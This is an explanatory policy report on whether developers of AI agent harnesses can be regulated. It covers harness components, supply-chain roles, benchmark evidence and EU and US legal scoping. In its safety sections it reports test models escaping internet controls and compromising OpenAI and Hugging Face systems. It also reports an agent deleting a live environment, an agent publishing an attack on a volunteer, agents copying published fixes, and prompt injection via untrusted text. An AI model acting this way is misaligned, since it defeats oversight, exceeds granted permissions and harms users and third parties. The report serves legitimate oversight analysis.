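# Overseeing the software built around AI models: can its developers be monitored?

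## What surrounds an AI model and who writes it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is such a model joined to software that turns its output into actions, such as opening a file, searching the web or moving money. Engineers call that software the harness, though "scaffold", "scaffolding" and "wrapper" are also common. Anyone who can program can write a harness, and rewriting it changes what an agent does even if the model is not retrained. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites several-fold differences in test scores for the same model in different harnesses. A government that watches only the companies that train models will therefore miss part of what makes an agent capable or dangerous. Whether it could also watch the people who write harnesses depends first on what those people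 write and who else contributes to the finished product.

In an invented example, a company of five people sells a bookkeeping agent to 2,000 customers. They rent a closed model for the agent instead of training their own. The model runs on its provider's machines, and they have never seen its trained parameters. They built the rest with an open-source agent framework, a free library of ready-made parts. The agent may read invoices and prepare payments, but it may not approve payments. They release a new version every week.

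### How the loop works

The model in that product cannot open an invoice. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It can produce a tool call, which is structured text that names an operation and supplies the inputs, but another program has to read that text and carry out the operation. The model also retains nothing from one request to the next, so Gertler and colleagues hold that it needs at least a memory and some outside tools before it counts as an agent.

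A loop connects the model to both. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for its own models, breaks the loop into five steps, and in the bookkeeping agent they would go like this:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt. It holds the company's standing instructions, the customer's request ("get this week's payments ready") and a list of the available tools, with a description of each.
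2. The model returns a tool call: read invoice 418. Nothing has happened to the invoice yet.
3. The harness compares the call with its rules and, if the rules allow it, runs ordinary code that opens the file.
4. The harness sends the model a second prompt, which repeats the request, the tool descriptions and the tool call, and adds the text of the invoice.
5. The model returns either another tool call, perhaps to look up the supplier, or a plain answer. A tool call starts another round. A plain answer ends the run.

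A short job needs only a few rounds. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a run in which a programmer asks an agent to fix some failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, then reports that all three pass. This takes four rounds, counting the final report. Larger jobs can take dozens of tool calls.

The person who configures the harness can limit a run by capping the number of rounds or the money spent (a cap of two rounds would have stopped the run above before the edit), or by blocking particular tools. The run continues after a blocked call. The harness sends back a rejection message in place of the result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Blocking one tool may therefore not prevent an action that the model can take another way. If the bookkeeping company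 had also given its agent a web browser, the agent might respond to a refused approval by trying to approve the same payment on the bank's website.

Most tools run in the developer's own application. Anthropic's servers run a few, including web search and code execution, and can make several rounds of calls to them within a single request. The model provider may therefore run part of the harness. For tools the developer runs, Anthropic receives the description, the inputs the model chose and whatever result the developer's code sends back, but never the code. The model provider could see that the bookkeeping agent had called a payment tool with an amount and an account number, but not what the tool then did.

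None of this takes much code. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the minimum contents of a harness: a system prompt (the standing instructions), a set of available actions, a way of presenting results to the model, a policy on how much history to include, and a rule for stopping. OpenAI's example of one complete round trip between a model and a tool that returns a made-up horoscope is about seventy lines long, though a product that handles other people's accounts needs a good deal more.

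### The eight components

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components so that products can be compared. They kept a component only if it recurs across systems, has its own mechanism or way of failing, and could plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. The definitions below paraphrase theirs, and the examples describe the bookkeeping agent.

| Component | What it controls | Example |
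|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | How the agent splits up a task, orders the steps and stops | It takes invoices one at a time, oldest first, and stops when none remain |
| Context and memory | What the model receives, and what the harness keeps between rounds or sessions | The model gets the current invoice and that supplier's previous one |
| Tool and action interfaces | Which actions exist, and how the model's output becomes an action | There are tools to read an invoice, look up a supplier and draft a payment |
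| Operational knowledge | Lasting instructions and procedures | A written instruction tells the model to flag any change in a supplier's bank details |
| Sandboxing | Technical limits on the files, networks and programs within reach | The agent can open one customer's folder and nobody else's |
| Permission model | Which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the harness forbids | Reading and drafting run automatically; the harness forbids approving a payment |
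| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the output, and records for diagnosing faults | The harness compares each drafted payment with the invoice total and logs every tool call |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries and time limits | After a lost connection the run resumes at the last finished invoice |

The company's promise that its agent cannot approve payments shows why these distinctions are worth keeping, even where two items look the same. The company could just write "never approve a payment" into the standing instructions, which would be operational knowledge that the model reads and may or may not follow. It could instead write a permission rule into the harness, which would block the call whatever text the model produced. Neither a customer nor an official could tell from the sales page which of these the company had done.

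Instructions can also drop out partway through a job. When the history of a run nears the limit of how much text the model can take in, Anthropic's framework replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit a specific instruction from early in the conversation. Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request, but a hurried developer may never read that advice.

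Sandboxing and permissions both restrict the agent, but either can fail while the other works. An agent that cannot leave one customer's folder can still delete the ledger inside it if the permission rules let it delete files. Strict approval rules don't help once a process has escaped its sandbox. Gertler and colleagues therefore object to descriptions with a single "security layer".

They acknowledge that their evidence comes from coding agents and that the fit with other kinds of work is still a hypothesis. The bookkeeping agent does one of those other kinds of work, and the components seem to fit it fairly well, but it is an invented example and therefore weak evidence.

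Gertler and colleagues' definition of the harness excludes the model's parameters and training data, as well as the environment the agent acts on, which here means the customer's ledger and bank account. In practice, the harness is harder to separate from the model, because companies train models with particular harnesses in mind. Anthropic has optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs that used its published tool definitions, and it reports that Claude calls those tools more reliably than equivalents that developers write themselves.

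The meaning of "harness" is less settled. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. In testing, "harness" often means a program that sets tasks for a model and scores the results. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, under which software qualifies only if it has a loop, tools that can change something outside the model, active selection of what the model sees, and at least one control that works whether or not the model cooperates. The last condition is sensible engineering advice, but it would be perverse in a legal definition, because a payment agent with no controls would fall outside the rules. An overseer needs the wider sense, in which the harness is everything around the model that turns its output into actions.

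### Who does what

The bookkeeping product involves five roles. The model provider runs the model and sells access to it. The framework author maintains the open-source library. The five-person company is the harness developer. Each of the 2,000 customers is a deployer, an organisation that puts the agent to use. The user is the person who types the request.

The framework author and the harness developer are the hardest to tell apart. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) describes frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, which generally supply ways to define the order of steps, call tools, keep track of state and coordinate several agents. Macedo treats a library as raw material if the developer still has to write the loop, and as a harness once it ships with a working loop, context selection and checks. Many frameworks already contain a small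 harness. The five-person company may therefore have written only a thin layer of its own, and the framework author's default settings may affect products the author has never heard of.

Deployers can also write part of the harness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, describes HubSpot's Breeze, which lets business customers build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot and the customer each contribute to the resulting agent, and neither fully controls or can see what the other contributed. A bookkeeping customer does something similar on a small scale when it adds its own standing instruction, such as to pay one supplier before the others.

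One organisation often holds several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Anthropic rents out models, publishes a framework and sells Claude Code, a finished harness for programmers. Companies have a commercial reason to combine roles. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that a model provider can lock in customers by bundling developer tools with its model, because software built around one model's quirks is expensive to move to another.

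At a small scale, one person can also hold several of these roles. A freelance programmer might download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, write a program that runs it in a loop, and set it to work on her own invoices. She is the harness developer, deployer and user, and no model provider is involved.

Legal texts divide this chain differently. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Under the Act, the bookkeeping company would be a system provider, and the framework author has no separate category. Singapore's guidance on agents separates platform providers from "system providers or app developers", according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *Regulating autonomous and agentic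 AI* (2026) uses "deployer" for the party that adapts a model for a particular use, which is closer to the harness developer in this report. Anyone comparing two sets of rules therefore has to check who each term refers to.

A party's legal role can also change after the sale. Suppose a private school bought the bookkeeping agent and adapted it to rank applicants. The EU Act treats access to education as a high-risk area, so the school would legally become the system's provider. The five-person company would then have to supply technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product into a high-risk system.

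Knowledge is spread along the same chain. Users understand best what they want the agent for, but may not know about limits that someone earlier in the chain discovered. Model providers know the model, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that they cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only in a particular combination of harness, tools and setting. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party bears clear responsibility. The harness developer at least knows which tools the agent has and which rules restrict it, and can change both. That is a fair reason to direct oversight at the harness developer, even though the five people in the example cannot see inside the model or see in detail what 2,000 customers do with it.

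### What an overseer has to decide

An official designing such oversight faces six questions, which are easier to take in order because each answer narrows the next. The first is whom to cover, which might be any or all of the five-person company, the developer of its framework and the freelancer with her own invoices. The second is how to find them. The survey by Staufer and colleagues is of little use for that because it leaves out agents built for a single field, such as bookkeeping. The third is what to observe in a product that changes every week, which might be the source code, the settings in force when a run starts or the tool calls themselves. The fourth is how to check it, since a developer's description of its own permission rules may be wrong or out of date. The fifth is what the checking costs, and who pays, when the developer has five employees and some fifty releases a year.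 The sixth is how to compel a developer who refuses, who may live in another country or may run an open-weight model that no provider can switch off.

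## How much the surrounding software changes capability and safety

Most rules for AI apply to models. The companies that train the largest models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have aimed their rules at the same few companies. Extending these rules to harness developers would cover far more people and cost far more. That is worth doing only if the harness significantly affects what an agent can do or how safely it does it.

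### The argument from systems gain

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that the software around a model changes what it can do. Testing a model before release, they say, relies on the assumption that training largely determines its capabilities. But after release, other people give the model tools, elaborate prompts or teams of cooperating agents. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement systems gain. It costs little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a good design once it is known, whereas a closed model's parameters stay with its owner. A developer can't try all the software that others will build around its model, so tests before release may understate what the model will later do. This gap could widen as models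 get better, because complicated software improves a competent model more than a weak one.

Two examples come from computer security. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Both cases illustrate the concern that surrounding software can change a model's capability and safety, but neither shows how much the harness contributed compared with the model.

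Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what a system can do. Many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so a regulator might get most of the benefit by watching the few companies that train them. They reply that as widely available capabilities improve, more people can achieve a given dangerous result, even if the maximum capability doesn't rise. They want oversight of harnesses to supplement oversight of models.

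The reply is reasonable, but it defends a weaker claim, that harnesses matter because they widen access. Improvements to cheap models widen access too. Goemans and colleagues also accept that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do. The size of systems gain is therefore an empirical question, best answered by holding the model fixed and changing the harness.

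### Comparisons that found large differences

One widely quoted figure comes from Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Mobile*. Their test contains 50 features that engineers at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, had built for its iPhone app. The agent receives a written description of the feature, usually with a design, and has to change a codebase of about 500,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 12% of the tasks in Cursor, a commercial code editor, and on 2% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. On 50 tasks that means six against one. Converting the other percentages in the same way gives this picture:

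| Model | Cursor | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| GLM-4.6 | not run | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 0 | not run | 3 |

The counts are too small to support Tian and colleagues' conclusion that the design of the agent matters as much as the model. If OpenCode's one success was also among Cursor's six, then only Cursor solved the other five tasks, and five tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in sixteen. The sixfold gap is also the most striking of several in the table, and the order reverses with GPT-5.1. When Tian and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code three times, it solved three, four and three tasks, so a difference of one task is within the variation between runs. Their tests also check the text of the code change without building or running the app.

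*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) used more tasks and a more controlled design, comparing two configurations of a single harness. The first gave the model the whole history of the run at every round and ended the run when that history overflowed the context window (the most text the model can take in at once). The second shortened old tool results as the window filled, prompted the model to try something else when it kept repeating itself, and caught a few predictable mistakes in commands. Lewis tested both with the open-weight model Qwen3.6 on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repairs to open-source software. The model fully solved 43 tasks with the first configuration and 72 with the second. Only the second solved 34 of the tasks, and only the first solved 5, a split very unlikely to arise by chance. The second configuration also helped three other open-weight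 models, one of which went from 22 solutions to 53.

The window in that experiment was only 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With a window almost thirteen times larger, the two configurations solved 102 and 101 tasks. In the small window, the first configuration kept running out of room and stopping, while the second continued and used about twice as many rounds and tokens. The package therefore seems to have helped mainly by continuing runs that would otherwise have stopped early. Lewis changed several things at once and ran each task once per configuration, so the experiment cannot show which change helped or how much the totals would vary if it were repeated. But for someone running an open-weight model on modest hardware, who is likely to be limited to a short window, this is a real systems gain, and no model provider could see it.

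*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is a broader survey, covering nine models on nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, it compares a harness written for that kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research from its code, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. These counts show a consistent direction but not the size of the gain. The general-purpose harness was usually cheaper. On a set of web-browsing tasks, Claude models did better in one harness and OpenAI's models in another. The paper also reports a ninefold difference in cost between two agents of nearly equal accuracy, but they used different models as well as different harnesses, so the difference is poor evidence about the effect of either.

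The same leaderboard later recorded a much larger gap with a then-frontier model. Its *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists that model's scores on CORE-Bench Hard as 42% in the specialised harness and 33% in the general one. The model scored 78% in Claude Code, according to the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought this result to the leaderboard's team, who spent three days validating it and then announced it in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Yet the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 42% in Claude Code. Either the old harness or the old model was enough to keep the score low, which supports both Goemans and colleagues on complicated harnesses and their critics on the base model.

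### Comparisons that found small ones

An agent's results vary from run to run even when nobody changes anything. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared this variation with the effects of swapping the harness or the model. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model little more than a command line, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks (the median across pairs of runs), the same percentage as rerunning with the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%.

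They also ran four of the models on a larger set of 445 tasks. On these, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points on average. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, the results ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. In a separate check with Claude Opus 5, removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command line, or going back to a release from a year earlier each changed the number of tasks solved by at most one.

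There were exceptions. Qwen3.8 scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, apparently because OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set. Cost varied more between harnesses than success rates did. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

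Liu and Han also calculated how many tasks such a comparison needs. A comparison with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Many published comparisons use closer to 45 tasks, so the gains they report may be noise, and they may miss real ones.

Other work supports this. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens used per solved task differed fortyfold. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, over which scores did not improve significantly and token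 use nearly doubled. If that is typical, most of the bookkeeping company's fifty releases a year will leave its agent about as capable as before.

METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. Sceptics suspected that METR's harnesses were limiting the models' performance. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares harnesses on two models, using repeated resampling of the results to see how often each harness came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's more elaborate harness in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

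METR cautions that people normally use the commercial products interactively, while its tests ran without anyone checking in, and that its adaptation of both products was still rough. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the result. The finding also comes from comparing good harnesses with each other, since METR's alternative to the simple loop uses sub-agents to propose and rate several actions before it carries one out.

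That last point probably explains much of the disagreement between the two sets of studies. Gertler and colleagues cite GPT-4's score on an earlier set of software repairs, which rose from 2.7% in an early harness built around document retrieval to 28.3% in an optimised one. Replacing a poor harness with a decent one can multiply a score, but switching between decent harnesses usually makes little difference for a strong model with enough room to work, although CORE-Bench shows that it sometimes makes a large one. A decent harness is also easy to get. mini-SWE-agent, which is free to download, roughly matched Claude Code on coding. Restricting who may sell coding harnesses would therefore keep very little capability from anyone determined to have it.

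A harness can also do the work itself. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which agents collect trade records from a deliberately unreliable data service. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the answer, which left the model almost nothing to decide, and the marking rewarded the right format even when the data were invented. When the researchers gave those decisions to the models and marked the answers against the true records, eight models scored from 0.974 down to zero. Some of an agent's ability can therefore lie in ordinary code that no test of the model would reveal, although code that downloads records reliably is hardly a new danger.

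### What the harness does to safety

Nearly all these comparisons count completed tasks, which is a poor guide to harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task. They also found agents booking flights with the wrong card. Two harnesses with equal scores could differ greatly in how often their agents make such mistakes.

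The largest reported effect of a harness is on safety. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then developed an evaluation of how readily its models attack infrastructure outside their assignment. Gertler and colleagues report that OpenAI found this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of OpenAI's research set-up.

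Gertler and colleagues warn against treating that as a general safety multiplier. The experiments were preliminary, they used a single evaluation, and OpenAI was measuring its own products. The harness and the system prompt also changed together, so the result doesn't show whether enforced limits or written instructions caused the reduction. Nor does a ratio show how much risk remains, because a fall from 20% to 0.2% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold. Still, even if the figure were ten times too high, the effect would be larger than almost any of the differences in capability above. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI adds that its production guardrails would have detected what happened.

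A harness can also create a weakness that the model alone would not have. Gertler and colleagues describe a reported flaw in a connection between Cursor and a database service. Text written by outside users reached the agent through the same channel as trusted commands, and instructions in that text could take effect with the agent's authority. The bookkeeping agent would be exposed in the same way if a supplier hid an instruction in an invoice and the harness let the model act on it.

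Permissions were central to an outage at Amazon in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon publicly disputed this account. It blamed user error in configuring access controls and argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It also said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region of mainland China.

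It is hard for outsiders to settle who was to blame, because Amazon has an interest in clearing its product and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. However, the two accounts are compatible on how the incident happened. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. An audit of Kiro's source code would not have found that fault, because it lay in the access that Amazon, as the deployer, had given its employee.

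Small settings can change how an agent behaves even when nothing malfunctions. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub instead of working it out themselves. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. That restriction changed the agents' approach to the task far more visibly than most of the later harness swaps did.

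### Which harnesses deserve attention

Goemans and colleagues would focus on systems that are significantly more capable than the model inside them, especially those built for coding, AI research or cybersecurity. They would ask makers of language-learning apps or customer service agents for little beyond what existing law requires. They admit that it will be hard to pick out the important developers from so many. It is harder still because the gain in capability depends on the particular pairing of model and harness. In the comparisons, OpenCode was the worst of three harnesses for one model and the best for another, so an official list of powerful harnesses could be wrong as soon as a developer switched models.

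Capability is only one reason to look at a harness. The bookkeeping agent almost certainly adds nothing to what its model can do, and an official could ignore it under Goemans and colleagues' test. But it handles the accounts of 2,000 businesses, and only a permission rule stops it from approving payments. mini-SWE-agent is tiny and gave no consistent advantage in the tests, but it gives the model a command line, and the damage the model can then do depends on the machine where someone runs it.

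An official who looked only for gains in capability would list a few specialised systems, mostly in software and security. Considering what agents have the power to do would produce a much longer list, including many ordinary business products. Less research supports the longer list, since the safety evidence consists of one developer's preliminary measurement and a handful of incidents. But an official can find out whether an agent can move money or delete a live system by examining its tools and permissions, without running 445 tasks to detect a difference of five points.

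## Choosing which software and which developers to cover

Developers need to be able to tell whether a rule applies to them before anyone inspects their code. Lawmakers have decided what AI rules cover based on what the software does, the field it is used in and the size of the company. They could also use the number of users or the capability that a harness adds to its model.

Two programs show how much the choice matters. The bookkeeping agent has 2,000 customers and a rule against approving payments. The other program is a 300-line script that a freelance designer wrote for herself and has never sold or given to anyone. It calls the same rented model, reads her invoices and pays them through her bank without asking her first.

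### By what the software does

The simplest definition covers any software that runs a model in a loop and carries out the model's tool calls. An official can apply it by reading the code or the list of tools, without testing how capable the agent is. It misses almost nothing, but it also covers software it shouldn't, such as a student's exercise or a hobbyist's program for sorting holiday photographs. A US proposal on automated trading had the same problem.

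California nearly enacted a definition of this kind. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it the next month. It would have applied to "covered models", mainly those that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. It would also have applied to "covered model derivatives", which included a copy of a covered model "that has been combined with other software". The bill separately defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model access to tools or data.

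An agent built on a covered model fits those words easily, but its harness developer would have had no duties as a developer, because the bill used that term only for whoever trains a covered model, or fine-tunes one (retrains it on extra data) at a cost of more than $10 million. The company that trained the model had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, and to take reasonable care that derivatives did not create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. It also had to be able to shut down derivatives, but only those it controlled. Harm counted only if the model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause it, so the company would not have been responsible for damage done by a harness's ordinary code.

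The bill left unclear whether sending requests to a rented model, as the bookkeeping company does, counts as combining a copy with other software. This question matters for most harnesses.

Under this approach, officials would not have to find thousands of harness developers, because a few large companies would be responsible for what everyone builds on their models. But those companies would be responsible for harnesses they have never seen, and nobody would have a duty to fix the bookkeeping agent's permission rules.

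### By field of use

The EU's AI Act starts with a broad definition based on function and then narrows it by field. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act doesn't need one because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system.

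The lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky, however, has warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions (reported in Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). This seems a minor concern for an ordinary harness, because a tool call is an output, and it influences the customer's ledger as soon as the harness carries it out. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

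The Act imposes few duties on software just for being an AI system. It bans practices such as harmful manipulation, and since August 2026 its transparency rules have required chatbots to disclose that they are chatbots. Most of the other duties apply only to high-risk systems. To count as high-risk, a system must be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, be a safety component of such a product, or have a listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

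The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, a delay of a year. By October, the European standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems and were still working on the rest. Systems already on the market get a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly, a test that will be awkward to apply to a product with fifty releases a year.

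To apply the Act, an official has to establish what a system is for, mostly from what its provider has written about it. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how. If a company describes its agent as a bookkeeping agent, the agent stays outside the high-risk class, because bookkeeping is not a listed use. If the company advertised it as "an assistant for everything in your office", the agent could count as high-risk, because office work includes hiring, which is a listed use. Ruling out such uses in the terms of service would not keep the agent out of the high-risk class if the rest of the sales material encouraged them.

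A developer cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting one high-risk job among several linked agents, since the European Commission would assess the whole arrangement as a single system. Merely adding a person who approves each result would not take a system out of the class either. A system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work can still drop out of the class, unless it profiles people.

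A small new feature can change whether software counts as high-risk. Suppose the bookkeeping company added a tool that estimates whether its customers' own clients are creditworthy. Under the draft, judging companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk, but judging private individuals is. The draft is less clear about sole traders. It counts them as natural persons even in their business dealings, but it also gives an example in which a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business falls outside the rule, as long as it uses only business data.

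A loosely worded list of fields catches far more by mistake. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs, banking, education and similar things. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. (They use a small business as their example, although by their own account the bill exempted small businesses that use AI.)

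A narrow list of uses, by contrast, can miss software that causes harm. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, describe an agent that wrote and published an attack on a volunteer in February 2026 after the volunteer rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent ran on a harness called OpenClaw. Neither writing software nor publishing an article is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. OpenClaw might still count as high-risk under the draft guidelines if its makers present it as suitable for anything, but that classification would depend on how they describe it and would be unrelated to the incident.

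Even for agents in the high-risk class, Gardhouse and Oueslati find that the Act falls short on performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. The gap on misuse matters most to harness developers. Model providers have to address misuse, but agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties. Those duties name familiar attacks such as poisoned training data, but not instructions hidden in content that an agent reads, such as an invoice. On oversight, the Act requires a way to stop the system and relies on there being a safe state to return to, which an agent that has already sent a payment may not have.

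The remaining gaps vary in how much they would affect a product like this one:

- **Performance.** The Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a right answer, which an agent allocating scarce housing may not have. A bookkeeping agent usually does.
- **Privacy.** The data rules assume a fixed set of data that the developer can check before launch, but an agent keeps collecting more as it works.
- **Equity.** The Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights leaves out many private uses, including employment.

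The longer paper by Gardhouse and colleagues considers agents that are high-risk and also run on the most capable class of model, so the gaps it describes are in cases where the Act applies most fully. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for better standards and official guidance, but neither measure would extend coverage to an agent whose use is not on the list.

Framework authors are largely exempt too. The European Union requires a high-risk provider to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs from them, but exempts anyone who publishes tools or components under a free and open-source licence. Other laws can still apply to a developer outside the high-risk class. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cyber resilience and product liability among those that can apply to an agent at the same time.

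### By the size of the company

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies at the frontier of AI instead of classifying models or uses. Their sample text covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

They argue against regulating models, starting with the threshold in SB 1047. The amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to danger, they say, now that models improve by working longer on each question. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly too small for the bill to cover. A harness that runs dozens of small models together could also be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them crosses the threshold. Regulating uses fails because nobody can list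 the future uses of a general-purpose model, and because its users can do little about a tendency to deceive that it acquired in training. Some risks, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff, come from neither models nor uses.

They compare AI with banking. US law regulates many banks as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulation works product by product because a pill does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory. The bookkeeping agent is more like a bank because it can change with each weekly release.

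A regulator with little technical staff can easily apply this spending threshold, because it can check a company's accounts without running any tests. Legislators can follow changes in spending more easily than changes in models. The threshold also covers the harnesses that frontier companies build, such as Claude Code and Codex, without anyone having to define "harness".

The weakness of the proposal is that it excludes small companies, and most harness developers are small. Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude them to protect start-ups and save regulators' time. They expect frontier companies, or firms acting for them, to build and control most of the widely used systems. That is plausible for general-purpose assistants, but much less so for the thousands of business products built on rented models. They also argue that capability and risk increasingly come from the software around a model, which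 is a reason to look beyond the frontier companies. However, they limit the proposal to frontier risks and accept that other risks may need other rules.

Another problem with their sample text is that it counts only spending on developing or training advanced models. A company could earn billions from harnesses on rented models and have no spending that counts, so lowering the threshold would not help. The rule would have to measure something else, such as revenue, as New York's law does. But a revenue threshold would cover a supermarket chain with a small stock-checking agent and miss three people selling a powerful hacking tool.

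The EU makes better use of size by reducing paperwork for smaller developers without exempting them from the rules. Small and medium-sized companies with high-risk systems may file simplified technical documentation and scale their quality controls to their size, but they must still provide the same level of protection.

### By the number of users

The argument for counting users is that a faulty release of the bookkeeping agent could reach 2,000 businesses in the same week, while a fault in the designer's script would reach one. EU law already counts the users of online platforms, and classes a platform as "very large" at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission supervises AI systems that form part of such a platform or qualify as one. The number of users determines who supervises the system but doesn't affect whether it is high-risk.

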